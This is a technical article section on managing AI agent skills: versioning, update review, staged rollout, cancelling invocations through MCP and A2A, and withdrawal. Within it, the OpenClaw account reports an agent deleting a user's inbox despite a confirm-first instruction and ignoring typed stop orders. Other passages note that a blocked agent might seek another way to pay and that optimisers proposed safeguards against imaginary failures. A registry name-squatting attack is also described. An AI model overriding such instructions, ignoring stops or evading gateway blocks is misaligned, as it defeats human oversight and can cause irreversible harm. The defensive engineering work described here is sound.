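The digest has to cover the whole folder, because a digest of SKILL.md alone would miss a changed script. Even a complete digest misses changes to a library that a script downloads each time it runs. It also doesn't show whether a change matters, since deleting a comma and deleting the 5,000-euro rule both produce a different digest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* that a digest establishes that the bytes are identical, not that their content is true.

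Changes to remote services are the hardest to detect, and they can happen even when the provider is careful. One example is the hosted-agent service of Kimi, a product of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Kimi's *创建智能体* ("Create an agent"), nearly every request must specify a dated version of the interface, and breaking changes appear only under a new date. The guarantee is weaker for beta versions. On 5 September 2026, Kimi began listing memory stores newest first instead of oldest first, while the version remained 2026-09-01-beta. A program that always took the first item would have started using a different store without any error message.

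Kimi published a notice of that change. If a provider doesn't publish one, the company can look for changes by repeating a fixed set of calls in a test account and comparing the results with earlier ones. It can test whether this check works by deliberately introducing an unannounced change.

A change of model is easy to overlook because nobody has edited the skill. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, measured how individual rules in a skill affect different models. They reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills, selected revisions that added a concrete rule, such as a command to run, and gave models the same request with the old and the new text. The added rules raised compliance on all 21 models, and the average increase across the 16 open-weight models was 41 percentage points.

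The effect was smaller for agents working over many steps, particularly when they could choose whether to load the skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points with or without that choice, though it ran each task only once. Three open models kept only about 38 per cent of their gain when they had the choice. Wang and colleagues designed every request so that the rule applied, and the models ran without extended reasoning, so these figures do not predict compliance in ordinary use. They do suggest that a company should retest the approval rule when it changes the model, even if the skill's digest is the same.

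It makes sense, then, to approve a combination. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) proposes a release baseline, an immutable list of the exact revisions that make up a system. For the purchasing agent, the list could contain the digest of the package, a digest of the payment tool's description, the model's identifier, the runtime version and the gateway's rules. It cannot include the provider's code, so for that code the company can only record when the payment service last passed its tests.

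### How three platforms select a version

Google's Agent Registry stores each version of a skill as an immutable revision, according to Google Cloud's *Manage skill revisions*. One revision is the default, an arrangement that Google Cloud's *REST Resource* calls a "floating track". A single command or a click on "Activate version" makes another revision the default. An agent can avoid the floating track by requesting a particular revision. ADK's *skills registry* shows that the function for fetching a skill in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) accepts an optional version. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026) record that Google released skill governance as a preview on 23 July 2026.

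Alibaba's Model Studio requires an exact version when someone attaches a skill to an agent and does not accept "latest", according to Alibaba Cloud's *Skill*. The version must also have passed a security scan. Existing agents remain unchanged when someone uploads a newer version or deletes the skill. This keeps agents stable but makes it harder to retire a dangerous version.

Kimi accepts "latest" as a skill's version but converts it to an exact version when someone saves the agent's configuration. If an employee later corrects a typo in the agent's instructions and submits the configuration with "latest" still in it, the agent could accidentally get a new version of the skill. For plugins, which bundle skills with MCP servers, Kimi chooses the version itself and rejects any request that specifies one. The configuration lists only a name and an address for an MCP server, with no field for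 a version, so the server can still change after the agent's configuration is frozen.

| Platform | Version that the agent receives | Who can change it | Sessions already open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Registry | The default revision, unless the agent's software requests another | Anyone who may update the skill in the registry | No stated rule |
| Alibaba Model Studio | The exact version attached to the agent | Anyone who may edit the agent | No stated rule |
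| Kimi hosted agents | The exact version fixed when someone saves the configuration | Anyone who may save a new version of the agent; Kimi itself for plugins | Keep the agent version they started with |

When agents use whichever revision is set as the default, one person can repair or break all of them at once by changing it. According to Google Cloud's *Manage skills*, the Agent Registry User role is enough to edit a skill's description, activate another revision or delete the skill. Because of the role's name, a company might easily grant it to people who only need to use skills. If the company wants one employee to write revisions and another to activate them, it has to look for narrower permissions and check that they separate the two tasks.

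When an agent is set to use an exact version of a skill, whoever can edit the agent decides which version it uses. This is usually better for a payment skill, because a change to one agent does not affect the others. With or without a fixed version, the provider of a remote service can still change how the service behaves.

The approval also has to refer to exact contents. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a system of coding agents whose developers tied every consequential approval to a version after code once changed following its approval. In the purchasing example, the reviewer should approve the digest of version 1.5, and the runtime should compare that digest with the package just before loading it. If the approval names only "1.5", a developer can edit the folder between review and release.

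Sessions that are already open need a separate rule. On Kimi, each session keeps the frozen version of its agent. On the other two platforms, what happens depends on the agent's runtime. Once the runtime has placed version 1.4's instructions in the model's input, activating version 1.5 in a registry does not remove them. If the runtime fetches scripts or reference files later in the session, the agent might combine the old instructions with the new scripts. A company can test for this by opening a session, loading 1.4, activating 1.5 and then asking the agent to run a script.

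For payments, the sensible default is to let each session finish with the version it started with and use the new version only in new sessions. If the old version is dangerous, the company has to end the open sessions instead.

### A controlled update

Liu and colleagues propose treating a skill like ordinary software, which they call Skill-as-Code. A new version goes through review, several kinds of test, a signed release, a staged rollout and monitoring, and can be rolled back. For example, the company might write version 1.5 of the payment package so that the agent can match an invoice to a partial delivery.

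The process starts with a written proposal that describes the change, explains the reason for it and lists the agents that use the skill. An AI system may well have drafted the proposal. Wang and colleagues found the signature of an AI agent or a bot on more than a third of the commits that revised a skill. Such proposals can address imaginary problems. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which, in 15 of 60 runs, automated optimisers proposed safeguards against failures that had never happened. A reviewer should therefore ask for a record of the failure, such as the invoices that version 1.4 could not match.

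Quessadda-Vial uses a dependency graph to find what else the change affects. The procedure marks the revised item, then everything that depends on it, and continues until there is nothing new to mark. A revision of the payment package would mark the purchasing agent and then, perhaps, the month-end accounts that rely on it. Depending on the policy for each link, the mark can block use of the dependent item until someone reassesses it, or only give a warning. The procedure starts from a recorded change, so a provider's unannounced change does not trigger it.

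The reviewer then compares the two packages. The reviewer should read the change itself rather than judge it by its length, because 55 per cent of the revisions that Wang and colleagues studied changed a rule or procedure.

Contract tests check whether the skill keeps to its declared inputs, outputs and permitted effects. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) describes a format in which every skill includes a test file that checks its code without calling a model. These tests are quick and repeatable, and they would catch a script that rounds 4,800.50 euros to 4,800. They cannot show how a model will interpret a reworded instruction. To test that, *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) suggests replaying representative tasks and checking whether success or safety falls or cost rises. In these replays, the agent should have to choose and load the skill by itself, as it does in normal use.

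The company also needs a rule for deciding whether the results are good enough. Liu and colleagues give one for skills that an automated process revises, and it works equally well for human revisions. It divides the measures into protected ones, which must not get noticeably worse, and targets, at least one of which must get noticeably better. With a tolerance ε for each measure, the company accepts the new version only if

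new ≥ old − ε for every protected measure, and

new > old + ε for at least one target.

Suppose version 1.5 raises the share of correctly matched invoices from 91 to 96 per cent, but lowers the share of large payments for which the agent asks for approval from 99.5 to 97 per cent. The average rises from 95.25 to 96.5, so a test based on the average would accept the new version. If requests for approval are a protected measure that may fall by no more than half a point, the rule rejects the new version because they fall by 2.5 points.

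Most of this is still only a design. Liu and colleagues tested a small program that controls access to data, not the Skill-as-Code lifecycle itself. They tried every combination of ten possible faults, and the program accepted the one valid request out of 1,024 and rejected the rest, as specified. It also refused data that had changed while its version label stayed the same, which supports checking digests at the moment of use. The program contained no language model, and Liu and colleagues describe the results as a check of conformance, not as evidence of safety in production.

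Quessadda-Vial goes further by providing a working implementation, with adapters for the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In her evaluation, configurations from all three kept the information needed for governance after translation into her model. She also proves that, under the model's assumptions, the marking procedure always stops and gives a unique result. Neither the proofs nor the evaluation address whether organisations that use the method release fewer faulty skills.

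*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that handles every step of changing a skill. It saves a snapshot of the skill, produces a structured comparison, conducts a review and issues a release. Given 125 source items, including documents, scripts and existing skills, the system turned 99 into skills it manages. Existing skills had the lowest success rate, at 16 out of 25, which is discouraging for an organisation that already has a large collection.

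To test the later stages, Huang and colleagues followed one piece of interface documentation from production through release, repair and a new version to archiving. This shows that the stages can work together. One case cannot show how often the review would stop a harmful change, which the study did not set out to measure. That rate matters because SkillWiki's own agents perform the reviews by default, although a user can intervene and overrule them. For a skill that moves money, a person who did not write the change should have to approve it.

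### Staged release and rollback

Suppose version 1.5 has passed its tests and the company lets it handle 100 payment calls while version 1.4 handles the rest. If a fault affects 2 per cent of calls, the probability that it appears at least once is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87,

or about 87 per cent. The fault would cause two bad payments on average. Had the company switched all 940 of the month's payments to version 1.5, it could have expected about 19. (These figures are again illustrative.)

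The calculation assumes that every call has the same 2 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. This assumption may be badly wrong if an agent loads the instructions once and then settles several invoices. If a session contains twelve payments, 100 calls come from about eight sessions. In the extreme case where a misreading affects either all the calls in a session or none, the probability of seeing the fault is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15 per cent. A fault that occurs only with one currency might not appear at all, because the 100 invoices might not include that currency.

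The 87 per cent is the chance that the fault occurs, not that anyone notices it. If monitoring recognises only half of the bad payments, the chance of noticing at least one falls to about 63 per cent, even if the calls are independent. If all 100 calls are clean, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The company would need 2,995 calls, more than three months of payments, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one call in a thousand. A staged release is good at catching common faults, but rare and expensive ones need tests that deliberately trigger them.

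The choice of calls matters as well as their number. Starting with small invoices limits the possible loss, but a trial of only small invoices does not test the rule for payments above 5,000 euros. The company could include some large invoices and have an employee check each one before the gateway releases the money. It should also assign each session to a single version and send any retry to the version that made the first attempt. Otherwise version 1.4 might use a new request identifier and repeat a payment that version 1.5 had already made.

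With exact versions, the company can stage the release by attaching version 1.5 to just one of its purchasing agents. On Google's floating track, a trial agent can request the new revision by name while the default pointer stays on the old one. Moving the pointer would switch every agent that follows it.

While the trial runs, the company should compare version 1.5 with version 1.4 over the same days. If errors rise under both versions, the cause is probably the payment service or something else they share, and a rollback would not help. The company should also decide in advance what will end the trial. One unapproved payment above the limit might be enough, while a few unmatched invoices might only justify a closer look.

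A rollback makes version 1.4 the active version again. It does not recover any money. It may also fail if version 1.5 has saved records in a format that version 1.4 cannot read, or if the provider has since dropped a parameter that version 1.4 uses. The company should rehearse the rollback before the release.

In Quessadda-Vial's model, a revision can only move forward, from draft through validated, approved, released and deprecated to archived. If the company deprecates version 1.4 on the day it releases version 1.5, it cannot later return version 1.4 to the released state. To go back to it, the company would have to allow the use of a deprecated revision or publish the old contents again as version 1.6. The company can avoid this by keeping version 1.4 released until the trial of version 1.5 is over.

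### How developers maintain skills in practice

Few skills seem to receive this much attention. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, collected 18,463 skills from the public registry skills.sh and 23,199 from GitHub projects. They identified copies by matching names and then comparing the text. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the least certain matches by hand and judged 28 to be genuine. After the team excluded skills unrelated to software engineering, 2,462 copies remained.

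Developers had copied about three quarters of these almost word for word. By 4 May 2026, they had made no local changes to 53 per cent of the copies. The original had since changed for 40 per cent of those untouched copies. Where both the copy and the original had changed, 62 per cent of the copies had not taken in the update. Together, these figures mean that nearly four in five copies whose original had changed had missed the update.

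The format was less than seven months old, so the period was short, and some developers may have updated their copies later. The sample also consists of public projects from one registry, so companies with private collections may behave differently. Copying a skill and forgetting it in effect pins the version by accident. This protects a project from unexpected changes, but nobody has decided that the old version is the right one.

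Gao and colleagues also examined 444 changed skills by hand. Additions outnumbered removals by 586 to 221, and by about six to one among skills that developers had written for their own projects. Instructions on how to deal with the user, which can include asking for consent, changed in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Later maintenance is therefore unlikely to correct a badly worded approval rule in the payment package. Reviewers should periodically read such rules in full, because comparing two versions shows only the lines that have changed.

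### Security fixes

Pinning carries a security risk because it also delays fixes. An agent pinned to version 1.4 keeps a known flaw until someone approves the fix in version 1.5, and a thorough review with a staged release could take weeks. Gao and colleagues did not record how many of the missed updates fixed security flaws, so their figures don't measure how much harm the delay causes.

Urgent fixes should have a faster route with its own approval rule. This is better than automatic updates, which would remove the delay but deliver a malicious version just as quickly as a repair. For the payment package, the company might require two people who didn't write the fix, one from security and one from the payments team, to approve it within four hours. They would run only the tests for approvals, recipients and duplicate payments, and the change could contain only the fix. If four hours is too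 long to leave the flaw open, the gateway can refuse new payments in the meantime.

The expedited route will attract attackers, since someone who has taken over a provider's account would naturally describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. It should shorten waiting and testing but keep the checks on the publisher's identity and the exact digest. The company also has to learn that a fix exists, so Gao and colleagues recommend alerts when the original of a copied skill changes.

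An ordinary review should follow within a few days, and the company has to decide what happens if nobody completes it. Returning automatically to version 1.4 would restore the flaw. Suspending the skill until the review is finished would be safer, even though employees would then have to pay the suppliers themselves.

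## How can a skill invocation be stopped after it has begun?

Suspending a skill keeps agents from starting new work with it, but some of them may already be in the middle of a job. Suppose the purchasing agent is working through a batch of 200 supplier payments at a rate of two a second. From the 66th invoice on, it overlooks the suppliers' credit notes and pays too much. An employee notices and presses a stop button. By the time the signal arrives, 120 payments have settled, 5 are in progress and 75 have not started. (The batch is invented, like the company's other figures.)

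The button's effect depends on what the company connected it to. It could block new payment calls at the gateway, send the provider a request to cancel payments in progress, end the programs on the company's own machines, or make the provider halt the work on its side. People call all of these "stopping", and each can succeed while the others fail.

### What each kind of stop reaches

| Act | Who carries it out | Effect on the batch | What may continue |
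|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing new calls | Gateway or runtime | Holds back the 75 payments that have not started | The 5 payments in progress; calls that bypass the gateway |
| Cancelling a pending request | The runtime or gateway asks; the provider decides | May catch some of the 5 | Payments that are too far along; the agent itself |
| Ending local processes and their children | The operating system | Ends the agent and its scripts | Requests that the provider has already accepted |
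| Stopping work on the remote server | The provider | Halts payments that have not yet reached the bank | The agent, which may send new requests |

The company has most control over the 75 payments it has not yet sent. Anduril, a defence company, makes the same distinction in its task software. According to Anduril's *CancelTask*, a task that has not yet gone to an agent ends immediately when cancelled. Once an agent has the task, that agent decides whether it can be cancelled and must give a reason if it refuses.

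This only helps if the agent makes a separate call for each payment. If it had uploaded all 200 in one file, the provider would already have the whole batch, and the gateway could not block any of the payments.

The gateway should block only payments, because cutting off all traffic to the provider would also block status queries and cancellation requests. The current MCP release makes this easier by requiring HTTP requests to carry their method and the tool's name in separate headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can therefore refuse calls to the payment tool and let status queries through without reading the message body. Revoking the agent's credential would also prevent new calls, but the agent may need that credential to check on earlier ones.

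When the runtime starts a script on the local machine, the operating system creates a child process, and the script may create more. On Linux, ending the parent does not normally end its children, so a company that kills only the agent could leave a script running and still sending payments. The usual remedy is to run the agent and everything it launches inside one container or control group, a Linux feature for managing a set of processes together, and then end the whole group. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) includes control groups among the mechanisms that could enforce decisions about agents at the operating-system level, but it proposes an architecture and reports no experimental results. Ending the group would not stop a job that the script had already handed to a scheduler or another machine.

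None of this recalls a payment request that has already left the company's systems. But if the provider cancels all five payments while the agent is still running, the agent sees five failures and may send five new payments to settle the invoices. The company should therefore block new payments first and then request cancellation. It should end the processes only after saving the identifiers of the payments in progress, because the agent's memory may contain the only copy.

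### Cancellation in MCP

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) explains that, in the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, how a client cancels an ordinary request depends on its connection to the server. If the server runs on the user's computer and communicates through standard input and output, the client sends a `notifications/cancelled` message with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason. If the server is remote and uses HTTP, the client closes the response stream, and the server must treat the disconnection as a cancellation.

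Over HTTP, a broken network connection looks the same to the server as a deliberate stop. If the agent connects through a gateway, the provider learns that the agent has disconnected only if the gateway also closes its own connection to the provider.

A server that receives the cancellation notification should stop processing, free its resources and send no response. "Should" is weaker than "must" in a technical standard, and the server may ignore the notification if it does not recognise the request, has already finished the work or cannot cancel it. A payment that the provider has passed to the bank could easily fall under the last exception.

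A cancellation may also arrive after the skill has finished. If it reaches the provider a tenth of a second after a payment completes, the payment stands. The protocol requires both sides to handle this, but the client cannot always tell whether the cancellation or the completion came first. A server that stops as requested sends no response, and the client should ignore any response that arrives late. Ignoring it is sensible for a web search that nobody needs any more, but a late response to a payment request may be the best evidence that the money has gone, so the gateway should record it even if the runtime keeps it from the model.

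In the official software kits, the cancellation signal does little by itself. In the Ruby kit, according to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, the server does not forcibly terminate a tool's code. It gives the tool a cancellation token, which a long-running tool is supposed to check from time to time. If a tool finishes after the server has registered the cancellation, the server suppresses the response. A payment tool whose developer forgot the check would thus complete the payment without the company receiving a response.

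Timeouts produce the same uncertainty as manual cancellation. MCP recommends a timeout for every request, after which the sender should cancel the request and stop waiting. Progress messages may extend the wait, but a maximum should always apply.

For longer work, a server can use the optional Tasks extension and answer a call with a task identifier instead of a result. The client then asks for the outcome with `tasks/get` and requests cancellation with `tasks/cancel`. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines five states: working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled. The server must acknowledge a valid cancellation request, but the acknowledgement confirms only that the request arrived. The server "is not obligated to actually stop the work", so the task may remain in the working state and end as completed.

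The state "completed" also covers tool calls that returned an error, so the company has to read the result before it counts an invoice as paid. The extension allows a client to delete all its data about a task as soon as it has requested cancellation. A company that moves money should instead keep querying until the task reaches a final state. The time for this may be short, since the server can discard a task after a set lifetime.

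A stop button for MCP has to support both cancellation methods, because the server decides for each call whether to create a task, and the client must not use `notifications/cancelled` to cancel a task.

### Cancellation in A2A

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client can ask another agent to stop a task by sending a Cancel Task request with the task's identifier. The server will try to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed". It returns either the task with its updated state or an error, for instance if the task has already finished. The client can safely repeat the request.

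An A2A task has nine possible states. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) groups them into two active states (submitted and working), two interrupted states (waiting for input or for authentication), four final states (completed, failed, canceled and rejected) and a technical placeholder.

A default setting can make a task hard to cancel. Unless the client requests an immediate return, the request that starts the task does not return until the task finishes or needs input. The server generates the task's identifier, so a client that uses the default may not have the identifier it needs to cancel the task. The client can avoid this by requesting an immediate return or by opening a stream, which starts with the task's details. Otherwise, it can search the server's list of tasks, but this delays the cancellation.

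| | Ordinary MCP request | MCP task | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to stop | Closing the stream over HTTP; a notification to a local server | `tasks/cancel` | Cancel Task |
| Reply | None | Empty acknowledgement | The task's updated state, or an error |
| Effect of a lost connection | Over HTTP, counts as cancellation | The task can continue | The task can continue |
| Way to learn the outcome | A separate status tool, if the provider offers one | `tasks/get` | Get Task |

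The row on lost connections shows a difference that can mislead engineers who work with both protocols. Closing the stream cancels an ordinary MCP request over HTTP, but an A2A task does not depend on any stream. An engineer who closed the stream to cancel an A2A task would leave the other agent running.

Even a task marked "canceled" may still be running. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* states that the status its agent framework returns "does not prove that an active worker has already stopped". Google Cloud's *Method*, which describes an earlier A2A interface, tells callers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The lack of updates does not show whether the work has stopped or is continuing unreported.

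A Cancel Task request also has no standard field for work that the second agent has passed to a third. The request contains the task's identifier, an optional routing field and free-form metadata. If the second agent does not forward the cancellation, the third agent keeps working.

### Settled, in progress and not started

The purchasing company's 75 payments that have not started are easy to deal with because there is nothing to undo. The gateway refuses them, and the company marks them as held in its own queue so that another agent does not pick them up. The company can release the money reserved for them and correct the amounts before it resumes.

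The company asks the provider to cancel the 5 payments in progress, then checks the status of each. Suppose the provider reports that it cancelled 2 before any debit and that 2 have settled, but the status query for the fifth times out. The batch now has 122 settled payments, 2 cancelled, 1 with unknown status and 75 held.

A payment whose outcome is unknown is the dangerous one, because sending the request again could cause a second payment. An idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries, lets the provider recognise a repeated request and avoid acting twice. The request identifier that the company uses for reconciliation can serve as this key if the payment tool accepts it and the provider honours it. A2A permits agents to detect duplicate messages but does not require them to. The identifier in an MCP cancellation message cannot replace the key, because it matches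 only one particular request.

An idempotency key makes a retry safe when the company still wants the payment, but retrying is not a safe way to check the status of a payment the company is trying to stop. If the first request never reached the provider, the retry would make the payment. The company should instead use an operation that only reads the status, keep the money reserved and wait for the bank statement if necessary.

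When the company restarts the batch, it can send any of the 75 held payments under its original key, because the provider has never received that key. The two cancelled payments probably need new keys, because the provider may have stored the original ones with the result "cancelled" and would then return that result instead of making a corrected payment. The company should issue the new keys only after the provider has confirmed the cancellations. It should also find out how long the provider stores keys, since a key no longer prevents a duplicate payment once the provider has deleted it.

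Cancellation cannot undo payments that have settled. Of the original 120, the first 65 were correct and should stay as they are. The other 55 were too high, as were the two that settled after the stop, so the company has 57 overpayments to recover, or 58 if the unknown payment also went through.

This calls for compensation. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the classic method for databases in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long transaction into a series of smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, and pair each step that may need undoing with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the work stops after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order. The outcome is therefore either

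T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

For a single invoice, the steps might be to reserve the budget, pay the supplier and mark the invoice as paid. If the company abandons the job after the payment, it first recovers the money and then releases the budget. Treating all 200 invoices as one saga would be a mistake, because the company would then have to reclaim the 65 correct payments as well.

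According to Garcia-Molina and Salem, a compensating transaction reverses the meaning of a step but does not necessarily return the database to its earlier state, since other transactions may have used the data in between. A supplier may likewise have spent the money or shipped goods because of it. A refund can take weeks and cost bank fees. Deducting an overpayment from the next invoice would often be simpler, but this works only if the company will use the supplier again.

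Some software can start the compensation automatically. Restate, a company that sells a system for running long jobs, keeps a journal of each step an agent completes. Its *A remote control for your agents* (2026) describes how a cancellation reaches the agent's code as an exception, which the code can catch to reverse earlier steps. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and the method works only if developers have written the compensations. For refunds, a person should probably check the list before anything runs. Each refund request also needs its own idempotency key, or a network fault could make the company ask for the same money twice.

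### Stopping time

The stop reached the gateway 30 seconds after the first overpayment began. At two payments a second, that delay allowed 60 overpayments to start, numbers 66 to 125. The whole stopping time has four parts:

stopping time = detection + decision + delivery + completion of work in progress

Suppose the dashboard took 15 seconds to show the fault, the employee took 12 seconds to decide, and the stop took 3 seconds to reach the gateway. New payments continue throughout these 30 seconds, and the company then has to wait for those still in progress. With 5 payments under way at a rate of two a second, each takes about 2.5 seconds, so the last should finish roughly 32.5 seconds after the fault began, if the provider cancels none of them and nothing hangs.

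The parts are worth measuring separately because they have different remedies. A faster gateway could save at most 3 seconds here. An automatic rule that compared each payment with the amount due after credit notes would remove almost all of the detection and decision time, and it would have refused the 66th payment. Such a rule only works for faults that somebody foresaw, so the button is still necessary.

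A stop signal can take time to reach every part of the system. If the software that sends the payments checks for the signal only every ten seconds, up to 20 more payments can start before it detects the signal. Gateways may also receive the new rule at different times, so the stop takes full effect only when the last one has received it.

The remaining 75 payments would have taken 37.5 seconds, so if the employee had taken 38 seconds longer to decide, the batch would have finished before they pressed the button.

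Slowing the agent down is a cheap way to gain time to stop it. At one payment every five seconds, the same 30-second delay would allow 6 overpayments instead of 60. The batch would take about 17 minutes instead of 100 seconds, which hardly matters for supplier invoices. For work that has to be fast, the company needs to invest in automatic detection instead.

### Safe stopping points

An immediate stop can itself cause damage. Suppose a company stops an agent after the provider has paid a supplier, but perhaps a second before the agent would have marked the invoice as paid. The invoice still looks open, so the company may pay it again in the next batch.

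A safe stopping point is a place in the work where no step is half done and the records match what has happened. For the payment batch, the natural place is after each invoice's ledger entry. The software checks for a stop signal there and, if it finds one, does not begin the next payment.

Cooperative cancellation looks better in this respect because it lets developers choose where a tool stops, which forced termination does not. The Ruby kit leaves the cancellation check to the tool, so developers have this choice, though a careless one can ignore the stop.

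Both protocols also create pauses during which an invocation can be stopped. An A2A task is interrupted while it waits for input. If the provider uses MCP's Elicitation feature to ask for confirmation before it debits the account, the company can stop the payment by not answering.

Restate lets a company pause a job instead of cancelling it for good, and a paused job can resume without repeating completed steps. However, if the job is paused during a payment and the journal does not yet contain the result, the resumed job may send the payment again, so the payment still needs an idempotency key.

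Waiting for a safe point is wrong when the current step is causing the harm. If the agent is sending customer records to an unknown address, the company should cut the connection and repair the half-finished state afterwards. Waiting also fails if the step hangs. A reasonable rule for the payment batch might be to allow the current step ten seconds, then force the processes to end and assume that any payment without a known result may have been made.

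### Typed instructions to stop

The employee could also type "stop" into the agent's chat window, which is the most natural thing to do but is weaker than a stop at the gateway. The model can react only after the runtime has added the message to the model's input, which may not happen until the current series of actions is over. The model then has to prioritise the new instruction over the task it was doing. Even if it does, its answer does not end a script that is already running or recall a request already sent to the provider.

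In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, had trouble stopping OpenClaw, an autonomous AI assistant she had given access to her email. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that her screenshots show her ordering the agent to stop.

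Yue had first tried the assistant on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which relays a TechCrunch report, her explanation was that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the runtime replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits into the model's input. The summary can omit an instruction to ask before acting.

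That would explain the deletions but not why the stop messages failed, since they were new and compaction had no obvious reason to remove them. The runtime may have held them until the agent finished, or the model may have received them and continued. The press accounts rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots and do not establish the cause. One case also cannot show how often typed stop messages fail, but it does show that a successful small test is weak evidence for the reliability of a control that depends on the model retaining an instruction.

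A stop at the gateway avoids both possible causes because, like an approval limit there, it works without the model's cooperation. The refusal has to come before the call. Sharma and Shah make the same point about filters that inspect an agent's output, which may run after the side effects have happened.

After the gateway has blocked the calls, the company can still use the typed message to tell the agent that the refusal is deliberate, which makes the agent less likely to treat it as a fault and look for another way to pay. The company can also ask the agent to list what it was doing, but should check that list against its own records.

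Yue could message the agent from a phone but could not use the phone to stop it. The company should make sure whoever is on call can reach the gateway's stop control from the device they carry, without going through the agent.

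## How can a skill be withdrawn from service?

Removing a skill from a catalogue is simple. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) includes pruning among ten basic operations on a skill library. But deleting the registry entry for the purchasing company's payment skill leaves the skill's folders on laptops, credentials that the provider accepts, supplier data on the provider's servers and the skill's name in configuration files.

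### A planned withdrawal

Suppose the company is moving to another payment provider and wants to retire the old skill by the end of June. (This scenario and its figures are invented too.) AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* is a useful starting point, though this guidance from Amazon's cloud business is about managing whole agents. It divides an agent's life into development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned stages. Each agent has a named owner who is accountable for retiring it, and a registry records its owner, stage and dependencies. AWS recommends automating the decommissioning steps, but only after a dependency analysis, so that retiring an agent does not break other systems. Most of this works equally well for skills.

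The company therefore starts by finding every agent that uses the payment skill. The registry lists only the dependencies that people entered. The gateway's logs show which agents have called the payment tool, but ninety days of logs would miss a job that pays supplier rebates every December. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* describes a similar problem with plugins for its assistant. Developers can search public plugins for references to a part of OpenClaw's software, but even a complete search that finds nothing "does not authorize removal", because private plugins may use that part. The company could look for uses it has missed by announcing a one-hour test in which the gateway refuses payment calls, then checking what fails.

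It also has to find installed copies. Searching for the package's digest misses any copy that someone has edited, and Gao and colleagues found that such edits are common. Searching skill folders for the provider's server address would find some of these edited copies.

Next, the company stops new agents from adopting the skill, which is the purpose of AWS's deprecated stage. This is difficult when agents search the registry each time they need a tool, because hiding the skill would immediately cut off existing users, while leaving it visible would let new ones in. The registry therefore needs to keep a list of existing users and show the skill only to them.

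The announcement should go to the owners of the dependent agents and name the replacement, the last day for new payments and the day the credentials stop working. Thirty days' notice may be enough for a skill in daily use, but the owner of the December job might not see the announcement until the autumn.

On the last day, the gateway refuses new payments and lets those in progress finish. The company then revokes the credentials before deleting any copies of the skill, because deletion is slow and hard to verify, and a forgotten copy that depends on a revoked credential cannot pay anyone. If other skills share a credential, the company has to give them their own first. It may need to query old payments or request refunds for months afterwards, so it should keep a separate credential that permits only those operations.

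Copies of a skill can survive on laptops and in container images, shared caches, backups and other teams' repositories. Restoring a backup could reinstall the skill long after people think it is gone. The company should delete the copies it can find and make its runtime refuse any package whose digest is on a list of withdrawn versions. It also has to end open sessions that have loaded the skill.

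The provider still holds supplier account numbers and payment histories. The company should export what it needs, check that the export is readable, and then ask the provider to delete the data, as far as the contract and the law allow. It should keep its own usage records and approvals, along with one copy of each package version in a place where no runtime looks for skills. An auditor who asks two years later why the agent paid a certain supplier will need the instructions the agent had at the time.

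Finally, the company reserves the old name permanently. *skills registry threat models* (2026), an analysis of weaknesses in skill marketplaces, describes the attack this prevents. If a registry releases a deleted name after a fixed period, an attacker can register it, publish a malicious package under the same version number and wait for users' software to reinstall it. If that software records installed skills at all, it typically stores a name and version but no digest, so it would not detect the substitution.

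ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, reserves a skill's name for 30 days after its owner deletes it, according to OpenClaw. OpenClaw also says that ClawHub identifies each skill by its owner and name together, and redirects old names after a rename. This should make it harder for a stranger to take over an abandoned skill, unless the owner's account name also becomes available. A company with its own registry can choose never to reissue a retired name. Expired web domains are also a risk, because whoever buys one could receive requests from forgotten agents, including their access tokens.

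### Retirement based on test results

A registry can also begin retiring an agent automatically when it performs badly in tests. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, designed such a system on AWS's Bedrock AgentCore platform. Its five states are draft, approved, published, deprecated and retired. An agent becomes deprecated if its scores fall below a threshold, a newer version passes the tests, or too much time has passed since its last evaluation. It can be retired only after the grace period has ended, its users have moved elsewhere and it no longer receives traffic. These conditions would suit a skill just as well.

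Kang and Wang registered six agents for personnel and compliance questions, using three models and two hosting arrangements. Each agent answered five prompts in the initial evaluation, 30 in all. Four agents reached the published state. The other two, both based on Amazon's Nova Pro model, stayed in the approved state because they scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the 0.70 threshold. To test the check for overdue evaluations, Kang and Wang backdated some timestamps and confirmed that the system flagged those agents.

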